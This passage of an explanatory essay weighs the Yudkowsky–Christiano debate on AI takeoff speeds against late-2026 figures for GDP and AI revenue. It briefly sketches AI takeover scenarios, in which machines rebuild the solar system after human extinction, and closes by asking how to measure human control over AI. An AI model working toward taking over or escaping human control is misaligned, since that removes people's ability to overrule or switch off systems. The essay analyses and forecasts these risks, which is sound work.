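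Total measured growth also depends on the order of events. Trammell imagined two histories whose economies are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but in one of them the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Because each year's growth is calculated using that year's spending, the two histories can show different total growth between 1950 and 2025. He concluded that real GDP is not really a quantity. This is a reason for caution when comparing GDP over long periods, but a doubling of output within a year would be hard to attribute to measurement alone.

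Human extinction would create a more basic problem for measuring GDP, because prices reflect what people are willing to pay. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that the GDP framing would probably still work if there were a way to put a dollar value on what the machines made for themselves. Machines rebuilding the solar system would then count as the largest boom in history, whereas GDP would be zero if it measured only the value of goods to people.

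### The figures in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI's abilities had grown far more than its effect on output. AI had helped to settle several of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same month, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money went on imports, which do not count towards US output. Including the stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from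 AI "debatable and not large".

Most of that 0.3% does not depend on what AI can do. Spending on construction crews and equipment would add just as much to GDP if the buildings turned out to be useless. The proofs hardly add to GDP themselves, because nobody buys a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It enters the accounts mainly through the salaries, chips and electricity that went into finding it. General technologies such as steam engines and computers can also lower growth at first, while firms pay to reorganise their work. Furman's estimate therefore shows that AI has not yet transformed production, but it shows little about how capable AI is.

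If Yudkowsky is right, we should expect ordinary growth before a catastrophe. We should expect the same if no catastrophe is coming, so ordinary growth is no evidence for his view. The gap between mathematics and GDP does support his more modest point that great ability need not produce much economic output. But regulation can't be the main reason for that gap, because mathematicians don't need a permit to publish a proof.

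The figures are also consistent with Christiano's view. In his simple calculation, AI produces about 1% as much as people do four years before it catches up, and growth at that point is still about 4%. But with world growth still between 3% and 4%, a four-year doubling could hardly be complete before about 2030, which limits how soon a slow takeoff could happen. If output doubled within a year before then, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. So if superintelligence arrives in the next two or three years, GDP growth may not rise noticeably beforehand.

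AI companies' revenue is a more sensitive measure at this stage. Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Christiano had argued in advance that such growth would count in his favour. He supposed that believers in a fast takeoff should expect AI to earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before the takeoff, with each tenfold step equally likely. On that assumption, there is a two-thirds chance that a fast takeoff would begin before revenue reached $100 billion, so passing that level without one should triple the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one.

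A critic replied that the fast-takeoff view implies nothing about how much ordinary AI will earn, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly a radioactive element decays. Translation alone was a $60 billion industry, so it had long been obvious that AI could earn more than $1 billion without being superhuman. This reply is good for earnings of $1 billion but weaker for $100 billion. The disputed part of Christiano's forecast, that AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars before growth explodes, has not been tested yet.

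But revenue that rises about a hundredfold in three years multiplies by about 4.6 each year, well above the dividing line of 3.2 in the simple sum. If AI's output kept growing at that pace, the takeoff would be fast even though AI had earned a great deal beforehand. Growth probably won't stay that fast, since revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of world product, and rapid growth is easier from a small base. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI produces, because competition can keep prices far below what the product is worth to customers.

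None of these figures measures human control. People could already be handing important decisions to machines in an economy where AI adds 0.3% to output, or still be firmly in charge of one growing at 20%. To measure control, we would have to look at who can overrule or switch off the systems, how far governments depend on taxes from human workers, and whether people still direct most investment. Labour's share of income would also show whether people were losing economic importance, even when total output grew at its usual rate.
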